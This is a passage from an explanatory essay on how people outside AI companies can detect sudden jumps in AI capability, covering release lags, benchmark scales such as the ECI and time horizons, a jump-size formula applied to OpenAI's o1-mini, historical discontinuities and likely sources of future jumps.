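# How Outside Observers Can Detect Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

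## What a sudden jump is and how its size is measured

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. Usually, a new model does somewhat better than its predecessors on standard tests, and its results fall roughly where a line drawn through the earlier results would predict. A jump is a result well above that line. The first people able to notice one usually work for the company that built the model. An outside observer is anyone the developer does not employ, from a newspaper reader to a professional evaluator who has negotiated access to the company's systems.

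By this definition, a jump can end at any level of capability. According to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel coined that phrase for a much stronger hypothesis, that AI systems will stay mostly inconsequential until one sudden jump produces an extremely capable one. Capability jumps can be far smaller, and some are of interest only to statisticians, which is one reason to measure their size.

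### Releases and capability

Most public evidence about capability comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics questions or a collection of software bugs to fix. The frontier is the best capability any model has reached so far. People normally count only public models, because outsiders can test them. A frontier model is one at or near that level.

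Besides the public frontier, there is usually a second frontier of internal models, which developers have but have not released. Staff train, test and adjust a model, and often use it inside the company, before management decides whether and when to release it. The release lag is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to test it, and outsiders rarely know how long it was. The dates in a public table of scores therefore reflect commercial decisions about release, and an outsider who plots scores against them has to infer when the developer first had each capability.

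### Three events that look alike

On a hypothetical benchmark, the best public score has risen by one point every three months. At month 12 it rises by three points. Each of the three histories below would produce this pattern.

| Month | Level shift: public score | Slope change: public score | Gradual internal rise: public score | Gradual internal rise: best internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
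| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| 3 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 103 |
| 6 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 104 |
| 9 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 105 |
| 12 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 15 | 107 | 109 | 107 | 107 |
| 18 | 108 | 112 | 108 | 108 |

A level shift is a one-off step up, after which progress continues at the old rate. Perhaps the developer found a better way to prepare its training data, which gave a single gain. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, such as a rise from one point a quarter to three from month 12 on. In the gradual internal rise, the developer's best model gained one point a quarter throughout, and only the release delay changed. For the first nine months the developer released each model half a year after building it, and at month 12 it released its newest model straight away.

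At month 12, an observer has the same five numbers in all three cases, so no statistical method can tell the cases apart. At month 15, the slope change differs from the other two, with a value of 109 against 107. The level shift and the gradual internal rise have the same public values in every row and differ only in the last column, which outsiders do not have. To tell these two apart, an outsider needs other evidence, such as the date the developer first had the model.

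These cases affect forecasts differently. After a level shift, the old forecast needs a fixed correction. After a slope change, a forecast with only that correction falls further behind every quarter, and by month 18 it is four points too low. The gradual internal rise leaves forecasts of the technology intact, but the public has had to absorb nine months of progress in three, and the company was ahead of its public models all along. The reverse case is more worrying. A developer that keeps a much better model to itself can go on releasing ordinary ones, and the public score will keep climbing by its usual one point a quarter even though capability has jumped.

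### Who can see what

Some outsiders can see more of that last column than others. The public sees the least. It has the developer's announcements, the scores that the developer and independent testers publish, and what people learn from using the released products.

Customers who pay to build on a model can also test a new release on their own work, where the answers have never been on the internet. They may notice that a task that failed last month now succeeds. But unless they receive a preview, they get access on the same day as everyone else.

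METR, an independent nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But much of its work uses public models, which it has to wait for as the public does and then take time to test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and the published list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

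Sometimes an evaluator also has inside access, meaning permission to see internal models, data or staff. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic document with some results of its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Readers do not always see everything an evaluator learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have much less evidence than METR had for checking those conclusions.

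Governments can also see internal models, and so far they have done so largely by agreement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The framework was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check what the tests covered. Government access can also change with politics. The American administration had asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and it reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). During the months when developers complied, British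 officials would have been closer to the position of a customer, who gets a model only after its release.

### Two scales of capability

To measure a jump, any of these observers needs a scale that stays useful as models improve. Single benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models soon get nearly everything right and their scores can barely rise further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out another limitation, which is that two models can be compared on a benchmark only if both have been run on it.

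One measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI set the units arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Old scores can shift slightly as new results come in.

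The other common scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed it. The hours are how long a task takes a skilled person with little prior knowledge of the project, not how long the model works. Since most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

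METR last updated its measurements of public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, which gives a rough way to convert between the two scales.

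### Turning a jump into years

A gain of six points on the ECI, or of seven hours on the time horizon, is hard to judge by itself. The research group AI Impacts has a way of converting such gains into time, which it devised for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of jumps in the history of technology. The idea is to ask how early the new result came:

jump size in years = (new score − previous best score) ÷ (earlier rate per year) − years elapsed

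AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. Five years later, something takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. In the invented table above, where the old rate is four points a year, the jump at month 12 is 3 ÷ 4 − 0.25, or half a year, in all three histories. For the gradual internal rise, that half-year is exactly the release lag that the developer removed.

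Because the formula subtracts the years elapsed, it gives zero when a field stands still for a long time and then makes all the expected progress at once. If a developer releases nothing for a year and then releases a year's worth of progress, an outsider is therefore less likely to mistake the release for a jump. The subtraction does not prevent this mistake when weaker models keep the public frontier moving in the meantime, as they do in the table.

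The hard part of measuring a jump is estimating the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last points of the earlier trend, without fitting a line. A researcher judges where that trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. If results start to arrive faster, the researchers generally wait for the third point before treating the faster pace as a new trend. They label a jump "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot of room for judgement.

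### September 2024

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the trend, o1-mini scores 136.64. The previous best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, at 130.00. The highest score rose 6.64 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years.

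Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 6.64 points would take about 1.1 years. Subtracting the 0.23 years that actually passed gives a jump of about 0.9 years. But the 6-point rate is based on scores up to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, so observers in September 2024 could not have calculated it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.19) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or only 3 points a year. At that rate, the jump is about 2 years.

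A third baseline, starting in February 2024, is at least as easy to defend. Almost all of those 3.81 points came after that month, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus (126.51). Three more record-setting models followed in under four months, so an observer who followed AI Impacts' practice of recognising a new trend at the third point could have adopted this baseline. It rises about 11 points a year, and most of the jump disappears against that rate.

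Then there is noise. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% confidence interval of 132.97 to 138.02. The calculation at both ends of it, for each baseline, gives these jump sizes in years:

| Baseline | Points per year | o1-mini at 132.97 | o1-mini at 136.64 | o1-mini at 138.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's non-reasoning trend | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
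| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

So the jump was somewhere between zero and two and a half years. The middle row is probably the best estimate now, because it uses ten models, while the other rows use two endpoints each. The bottom row is especially sensitive to error in GPT-4's score, which has an interval of 120.78 to 130.06. If the true score were at the top of that range, the frontier would not have moved before September 2024, so the earlier rate would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

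None of this would have counted in AI Impacts' survey, which ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress. That threshold suits ships and bridges, but it is too high for AI. At 6 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would take more than 60 points, while the entire rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, was 36. Observers of AI have to detect jumps equal to months of progress, and the measurement uncertainty is as large as a jump of that size.

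No one could have done this calculation at the time, because the scale depends on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and the scores are from September 2026. Even with hindsight, o1-mini alone does not clearly depart from Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models. Its score of 136.64 lies within the trend's 90% band for mid-September 2024, which is about 127 to 138.

Later models showed that the jump was both a level shift and a slope change, in the terms of the invented table. Epoch AI's two fitted lines are about 4.7 points apart on the day of o1-mini's release, and after September 2024 the frontier advanced by 14 points a year. By June 2026 the newer line was about 18 points above where the old one would have been. The initial step accounts for fewer than five of those points, so a formula that measures steps captures only the smaller part of the change. Epoch AI's table lists only release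 dates, so it cannot show whether capability had risen gradually inside OpenAI, or how much of the step OpenAI had already had for months.

### The same calculation on another scale

The formula also works for a quantity that grows exponentially, with doublings in place of points. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for a second case. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, an increase of 1.26 doublings. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the jump is roughly 1.26 ÷ 2 − 0.21 years, or five months. But the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would be two months behind the trend, and at the high end it would be more than a year and a half ahead. The interval was wide because METR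 had few very long tasks and the model was close to the limit of what its task set could measure.

More tasks would narrow the interval, but they would not fix a second problem, which is that equal steps on a scale may not be equally hard to make. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model whose horizon crossed that easier range would have appeared to jump, and the formula would have converted that jump into years of progress.

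Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, and that a ranking cannot show how much better one model is than another or whether progress is accelerating. Converting a jump from points to years partly solves this problem. Multiplying every ECI score by ten leaves the jump in years unchanged, because the unit cancels, but stretching the upper half of the scale relative to the lower half changes it. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that, in theory, a ten-point difference means the same anywhere on the scale, but notes that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

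If Lewis is right, o1-mini was still better than any public model before it, but "about a year better" partly reflects how Epoch AI built the scale. This objection is probably too pessimistic when scales based on different tasks put the jump at a similar number of years, but it is a good one when the jump shows up on only one scale.

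## How often jumps happen and where in AI they are likely to arise

A high score should surprise an observer more if jumps are rare. If they are very rare, most scores that look like jumps will be errors or luck. The history of technology and AI's short record each give a rough estimate of how often jumps happen.

### A survey of 38 trends

AI Impacts devised its jump-size formula for a survey of 38 trends, including building heights, book prices and the warmest temperature at which a material superconducts. The researchers were looking for abrupt progress, so they did not pick the trends at random. According to Discover, they offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples.

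*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor. Five more events put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 put one at least ten years ahead, but in trends so noisy, short or sparse that Grace did not find the departure clearly remarkable.

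Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Before them, explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This jump in power by weight did not bring a jump in cost-effectiveness, because the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same job.

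The Great Eastern is a much less clear example of a jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all large ships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which steepens towards a vertical line. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

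Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends and made up about 14% of all progress. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, and about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Because AI Impacts looked for jumpy trends, Grace treats 32% as at best an upper limit on the chance that an ordinary trend contains one. Some of the data is also unreliable, and many steps needed judgement. Grace would not have been surprised if one or two of the ten events changed on closer inspection, but would have been surprised if more than three did.

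None of these rates carries over directly to AI, where much smaller jumps matter. The patterns across the 38 trends are more useful. The pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but it fits September 2024, when a level shift and a slope change happened together. An outside observer who has just confirmed a level shift therefore has good reason to start looking for a slope change.

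Narrow measures also jumped much more often than broad ones. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the unclear ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. By analogy, an observer should expect more jumps on any single benchmark than on an index that combines dozens, and should be less impressed by a jump on a single benchmark.

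Grace found no substantial jump in either of the two trends that concerned AI. Computer chess improved so steadily that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But both leads were large by the standard an observer of AI needs today, since o1-mini was at most two and a half years ahead of its trend.

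Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of recent language models' capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. That is one break in about four years of data, so a reasonable starting estimate is a one in four chance of a break each year. This estimate is based on only one break, and the comparison could not have found a second because none of the eight curves allowed for more than one.

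### Is AI unusually lumpy?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would call that estimate too high for very large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with a few bigger ones now and then. He gave the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where even the biggest steps are a small part of the total improvement. A big idea usually needs many small complementary ones before it works, which makes its effect more gradual. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a "lump", meaning a large piece of progress, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

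He also relied on citations. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution has much the same shape. But Hanson acknowledged that fields might differ in lumpiness in some deeper way that citations do not reflect. If the distribution has the same shape however lumpy the field is, it cannot help anyone decide whether AI is an exception.

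Hanson concluded in the same interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Seven years later, models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, so his estimate looks far too long. But the forecast also depended on his guess about how much work remained, so its failure does not refute what he said about lumps.

People who expect a large jump often argue that intelligence may be simple. If it depends mostly on one algorithm, researchers might find that algorithm in one step and gain enormously. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. AI Impacts left the question open, but said it would raise its estimate of the chance of a jump around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had already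 been working to improve. The reasoning models of 2024 meet that condition only if about a year's worth of progress counts as a substantial jump.

Experiments on where past gains came from have provided better evidence that progress comes in jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It attributed about a fifth of this progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. That is equivalent to nearly two years of progress, which makes the transformer a sizable jump but not the dominant source of the gains.

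Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the total gain from algorithmic progress. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and found that most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Two changes stood out because their benefit grew with the amount of computation. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a corrected rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. At the scale of computation used in 2023, they estimate the first was worth a factor of 352 and the second 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

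The 88% figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. It is also sensitive to how LSTMs improve with size. Their reconstruction accounts for a factor of only 3,360, leaving a further factor of 6.5 unexplained. That remainder could well consist of the many small improvements Hanson has in mind.

Even if AI progress comes from a few large ideas, as Hanson's opponents argue, an observer may not have much reason to expect sudden jumps in scores. The transformer was one idea, but its benefit arrived gradually. In experiments, it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one, and developers gained the larger saving only as they spent more on computation over the following years. How suddenly results improve depends on how fast developers can scale an idea up.

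### New training methods

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a fast scale-up. To make one, developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of human data. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and gets feedback on its solutions.

When reasoning training was new, it produced large gains for little extra computation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, the probable basis of o1, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training computation to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions, although making o1 had probably taken less than 20% more computation in total. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from no gain to the equivalent of 100 times as much pre-training computation, with a central estimate of ten times.

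A common argument against sudden jumps is that researchers try ideas on a small scale first. The early versions are poor, and an idea improves for a while before it beats everything else. Reasoning models followed this course. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023. On a chart OpenAI published, the first version of o1 used about 1/10,000 as much computation as its successor, o3, probably counting only the reasoning stage. That first version scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The finished o1 used a tenth as much computation as o3, which came out four months later.

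This argument is sound, but it shows only that the gain is spread out, and it may be spread over a short period. A developer that scales up tenfold every four months reaches a 10,000-fold increase in 16 months. Total training computation at the frontier has grown about fourfold a year, a rate at which the same increase would take more than six and a half years. The scale-up can be fast when the method is still very cheap compared with the developer's other spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that increasing spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

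One exception to the argument is that some methods help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse while improving large ones. Small trials of such methods would give little warning, even to the developer. Epoch AI found in its review of the literature that other methods help at every size, such as layer normalisation, a standard way of stabilising training. An academic group with a modest budget can confirm gains from these methods, but not a gain that appears only in a training run costing many millions.

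A training method that at first produces gains with little computation eventually needs far more to keep producing them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculated from OpenAI's results that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning this much because they started from a very low base, and Ord expected further increases to become impractical soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of a base model and a reasoning component, and expects the reasoning component to level off unless new breakthroughs replace it. As of November 2026, the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, so no plateau had appeared. Reinforcement learning may have been able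 to scale further than the two papers expected, or the gains may have started coming from something else, and outsiders cannot tell which from public scores.

A new training method would probably produce uneven gains. Reasoning models improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and so provide feedback for training. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. Of the four measures, the only one on which Epoch AI saw no acceleration gave models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. An outsider who sees scores rise steeply in some subjects and hardly at all in others should suspect a new method before general acceleration.

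A second sign that customers could have noticed was longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on as without it, which raises the cost of using it. The developer may also announce what is coming. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that within a week of o1-preview's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman compared it to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and predicted massive improvements over the coming years. Anyone who believed him would have forecast the slope change almost from the first day, but chief executives often predict massive improvements, so such statements are weak evidence on their own.

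### Automated AI research

A new training method raises capability once, or until it can't be scaled any further. But automated AI research could keep raising the rate of progress, because AI systems would do the work that produces better AI systems.

*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops of this kind. AI could improve software, including training methods and artificial training data, it could design better chips, or AI and robots could build more chips. Forethought says it has limited confidence in the note.

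| Feedback loop | Built-in delay | Work to automate | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model, less for later adjustments | Entirely virtual, fairly narrow, with much data online | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to get a new design into factories and produce a stock | Entirely virtual, more varied, with less data online | 2 to 4 times from a very fast AI designer, 4 to 14 times from a perfect chip within two years |
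| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Mostly physical | Probably the smallest |

Software could change fastest, for several reasons that reinforce one another. A better training method can go into the next model within months, while a better factory has to be built first. Software research involves no physical work, and the experts the AI would need to learn from already work for the company. A leading developer had a few hundred people on software research in 2025, and once AI can do their jobs, the same company could have the equivalent of millions.

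Millions of researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would still have to share the same computers for their experiments and wait for models to train. This is why the estimates in the table, which are very speculative, stop at 20. Automation would also come gradually, as AI took over one task after another. Forethought measures this transition by comparing how much the pace of progress rises when the number of AI researchers grows by 1% with how much it rises when the number of human researchers does. The transition starts when the rise from AI researchers is a tenth of the rise from human researchers, and ends when it is nine tenths. By this definition, it could take from months to decades.

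AI Impacts was unconvinced by the general argument for an explosion, because feedback loops are common and very few run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything around them. That is a fair reason for doubt, but a much smaller change would concern an observer. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before, mostly because AI was helping with research. That estimate already falls at the bottom of Forethought's range.

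A doubling in the pace of AI progress is hard to see from outside. The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points a quarter. If the pace doubled, the frontier would gain 7 points in the first quarter, and the extra 3.5 points would be less than the width of o1-mini's confidence interval, which is about five points. If the pace rose twentyfold, the frontier would gain 70 points in the quarter, nearly twice the entire rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and the change would be obvious without statistical analysis. Most of the plausible range lies between these cases, and an outsider could miss a change in the lower part of it for several releases.

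Automated research would also affect scores differently than a new training method would. At first, scores might rise faster without a sudden jump. The gains could be spread across many kinds of tasks, since the AI systems doing the research could work on many weaknesses at once, though they would probably make the most progress where results are easy to check. The developer would see its own research speed up before any model that benefited from it was ready for release.

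### Abilities that appear abruptly

Both of those sources change how developers make models. Some researchers have argued that jumps can also happen when developers simply make models larger.

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly at a certain size. On some tests, performance stays close to guessing as models grow, then rises steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that such rises are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Flat scores would therefore not assure an outside observer that the next model will lack an ability.

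Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, gets about 11% of the sums right, and one that gets each digit right 95% of the time gets about 60% right. As accuracy per digit improves steadily, the share of correct sums stays low for a long time and then climbs. When researchers give partial credit, many of the sudden rises become smooth curves.

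This reply is convincing for tests of that kind, but it does not cover every case. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of chance in training, which most studies of model size leave out. Training starts from random numbers, and the data arrives in random order. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they cannot see how much the results would vary between runs.

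Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They tested the models on 40-digit numbers, so a model had to learn a method that worked beyond the lengths it had seen. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned such a method and those that had not, with few in between. The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Results could jump in the same way across a series with only one model trained at each size.

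They then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error, and the models still fell into two groups. So for these tasks the jump in an individual model was real, although the chance of a jump changed smoothly. They did find one abrupt change in that chance. No model with fewer than three layers, or below a certain width, learned the method.

Repeating this with a large language model from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers took a published model with half a billion parameters, erased some of its final layers and retrained it 80 times for each mixture of data. When 5% of the data was multiple-choice questions, most runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. Much of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in the required format,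 so the experiment is a rather modest example of a new ability, and its results may not carry over to the largest models.

If chance also affects which skills frontier models learn, outsiders will misread some releases. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of learning a skill at one size and a 60% chance at the next size up, and a developer trains one model at each size. There is a 42% chance that only the larger model learns the skill, which would look like a jump. There is a 12% chance that only the smaller model learns it, so the larger one would seem to have lost an ability. Outsiders could infer little from either result about another company's next model.

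A jump can happen without a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. It adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also treats the dispute as open, but describes the overall trend as steady enough for institutions to plan around. A steady overall trend is compatible with sudden leaps in particular skills.

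An index like the ECI is a poor place to look for abrupt abilities, because a leap on one of its many benchmarks has only a limited effect on the total. An abrupt ability would show up as a sharp rise on a narrow test while scores on related tests stayed close to their old trends. Anyone with access to the model can look for this pattern, but they have to think of the right test, and they usually can't start until the day the model is released.

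### Smooth progress that crosses a threshold

The arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain jumps away also produces jumps that matter. A customer who needs a long job finished often can't give partial credit the way a test's author can, because one uncorrected mistake may ruin the whole job.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The chance of success is then the reliability of one step to the 50th power. If that reliability rises from 95% to 99%, the chance of success rises from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks.

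| Reliability per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the first row and the fourth, someone who tests individual steps sees a rise of four percentage points, while someone who delegates the 50-step task sees a tool that almost always fails become one that usually works. Most of the change for a 200-step task is still to come.

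The time horizon removes much of this effect because it fixes the success rate and lets the length of the task vary. At 95% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing about 69, roughly five times as many. If all steps take a person equally long, the horizon has doubled a little more than twice, which takes between eight and nine months at one doubling every 3.6 months. So the success rate on a 50-step task could go from 8% to 61% in less than a year while the horizon stayed exactly on trend.

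Real tasks are more forgiving than this. An AI system may notice its mistake and go back, and a person may check its work halfway through. Mistakes also tend to cluster, since a model that misunderstands a job will get many steps wrong for the same reason. The calculation shows how steep the change can be, but it can't reliably predict the month a particular job becomes possible.

Two of the ten largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic because they could not fly that far. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, so with enough range it would have been roughly six years ahead of the fastest liners. By 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed without stopping, it was around four times as fast as a liner. AI Impacts puts that jump at 351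 years. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, produced a jump of about 500 years. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to be very fast to go that far, so Grace argues that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often cause jumps in the value of a technology, because companies will pay a lot to cross a valuable threshold early, and the first products to cross it will be expensive. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed a certain speed. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to build it, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. This probably smooths the economic effects of AI. But bullet speed still jumps in the example, so the argument does not help an observer who is worried about what a system can do at any price.

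Customers are well placed to notice when AI crosses the threshold of being able to do a job, because they know which jobs they have tried and failed to hand over. But anyone who tracks reliability or task length can see the crossing coming, which is unusual among the four sources of jumps.

### Which source an outsider could see first

The ranking below is for outsiders without inside access. It counts from the time when the capability starts to rise inside the company.

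| Rank | Source | Earliest useful sign | Usual pattern in public scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth progress past a threshold | A forecast from public trends, months ahead | No break in the time horizon, steep rise on tasks of fixed length |
| 2 | New training method | Reports and staff remarks before release, then a weak first version | Level shift and slope change, uneven across subjects |
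| 3 | Abrupt ability | Tests on the day of release | Sharp rise on a narrow test |
| 4 | Automated AI research | Several releases that arrive early or score above trend | Slope change, possibly with no step |

The gap between the first two ranks is large because outsiders can anticipate a threshold without secret information, whereas those who hear about a new method still have to guess whether it will work. Reasoning models rank this high partly because OpenAI released an early version before doing most of the scaling. If a developer kept such a method secret until it had scaled it up, this source would fall to third or fourth.

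The order of the last two is less certain. An abrupt ability appears without warning, but a single good test can reveal it, whereas a faster pace of research changes the visible trend only after it has affected several models. Public models get better at research tasks well before they transform a company's work. Outsiders can measure that improvement, which shows that a speed-up has become possible but not that one has begun. An evaluator with inside access could compare the company's research output from month to month, so for that evaluator automated research might move from last place to second.

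## What evolutionary and organisational change suggest about where to look

An outsider who knows what can cause a jump still doesn't know which researchers will have it first. A common guess is a small group working out of sight. Much of that guess's appeal comes from punctuated equilibrium, a theory about how species change and how little of that change fossil collectors can see. Writers on companies, technology and now AI have borrowed the theory. The part about what collectors miss is more useful for people watching AI.

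### Why collectors miss the change

For a century after Darwin, most palaeontologists expected a species to turn into its successor slowly, across its whole range, leaving a long series of intermediate forms in the rocks. Collectors rarely found such series, and they blamed gaps in the record. In 1972, Eldredge and Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* that many of the breaks between fossil species were real.

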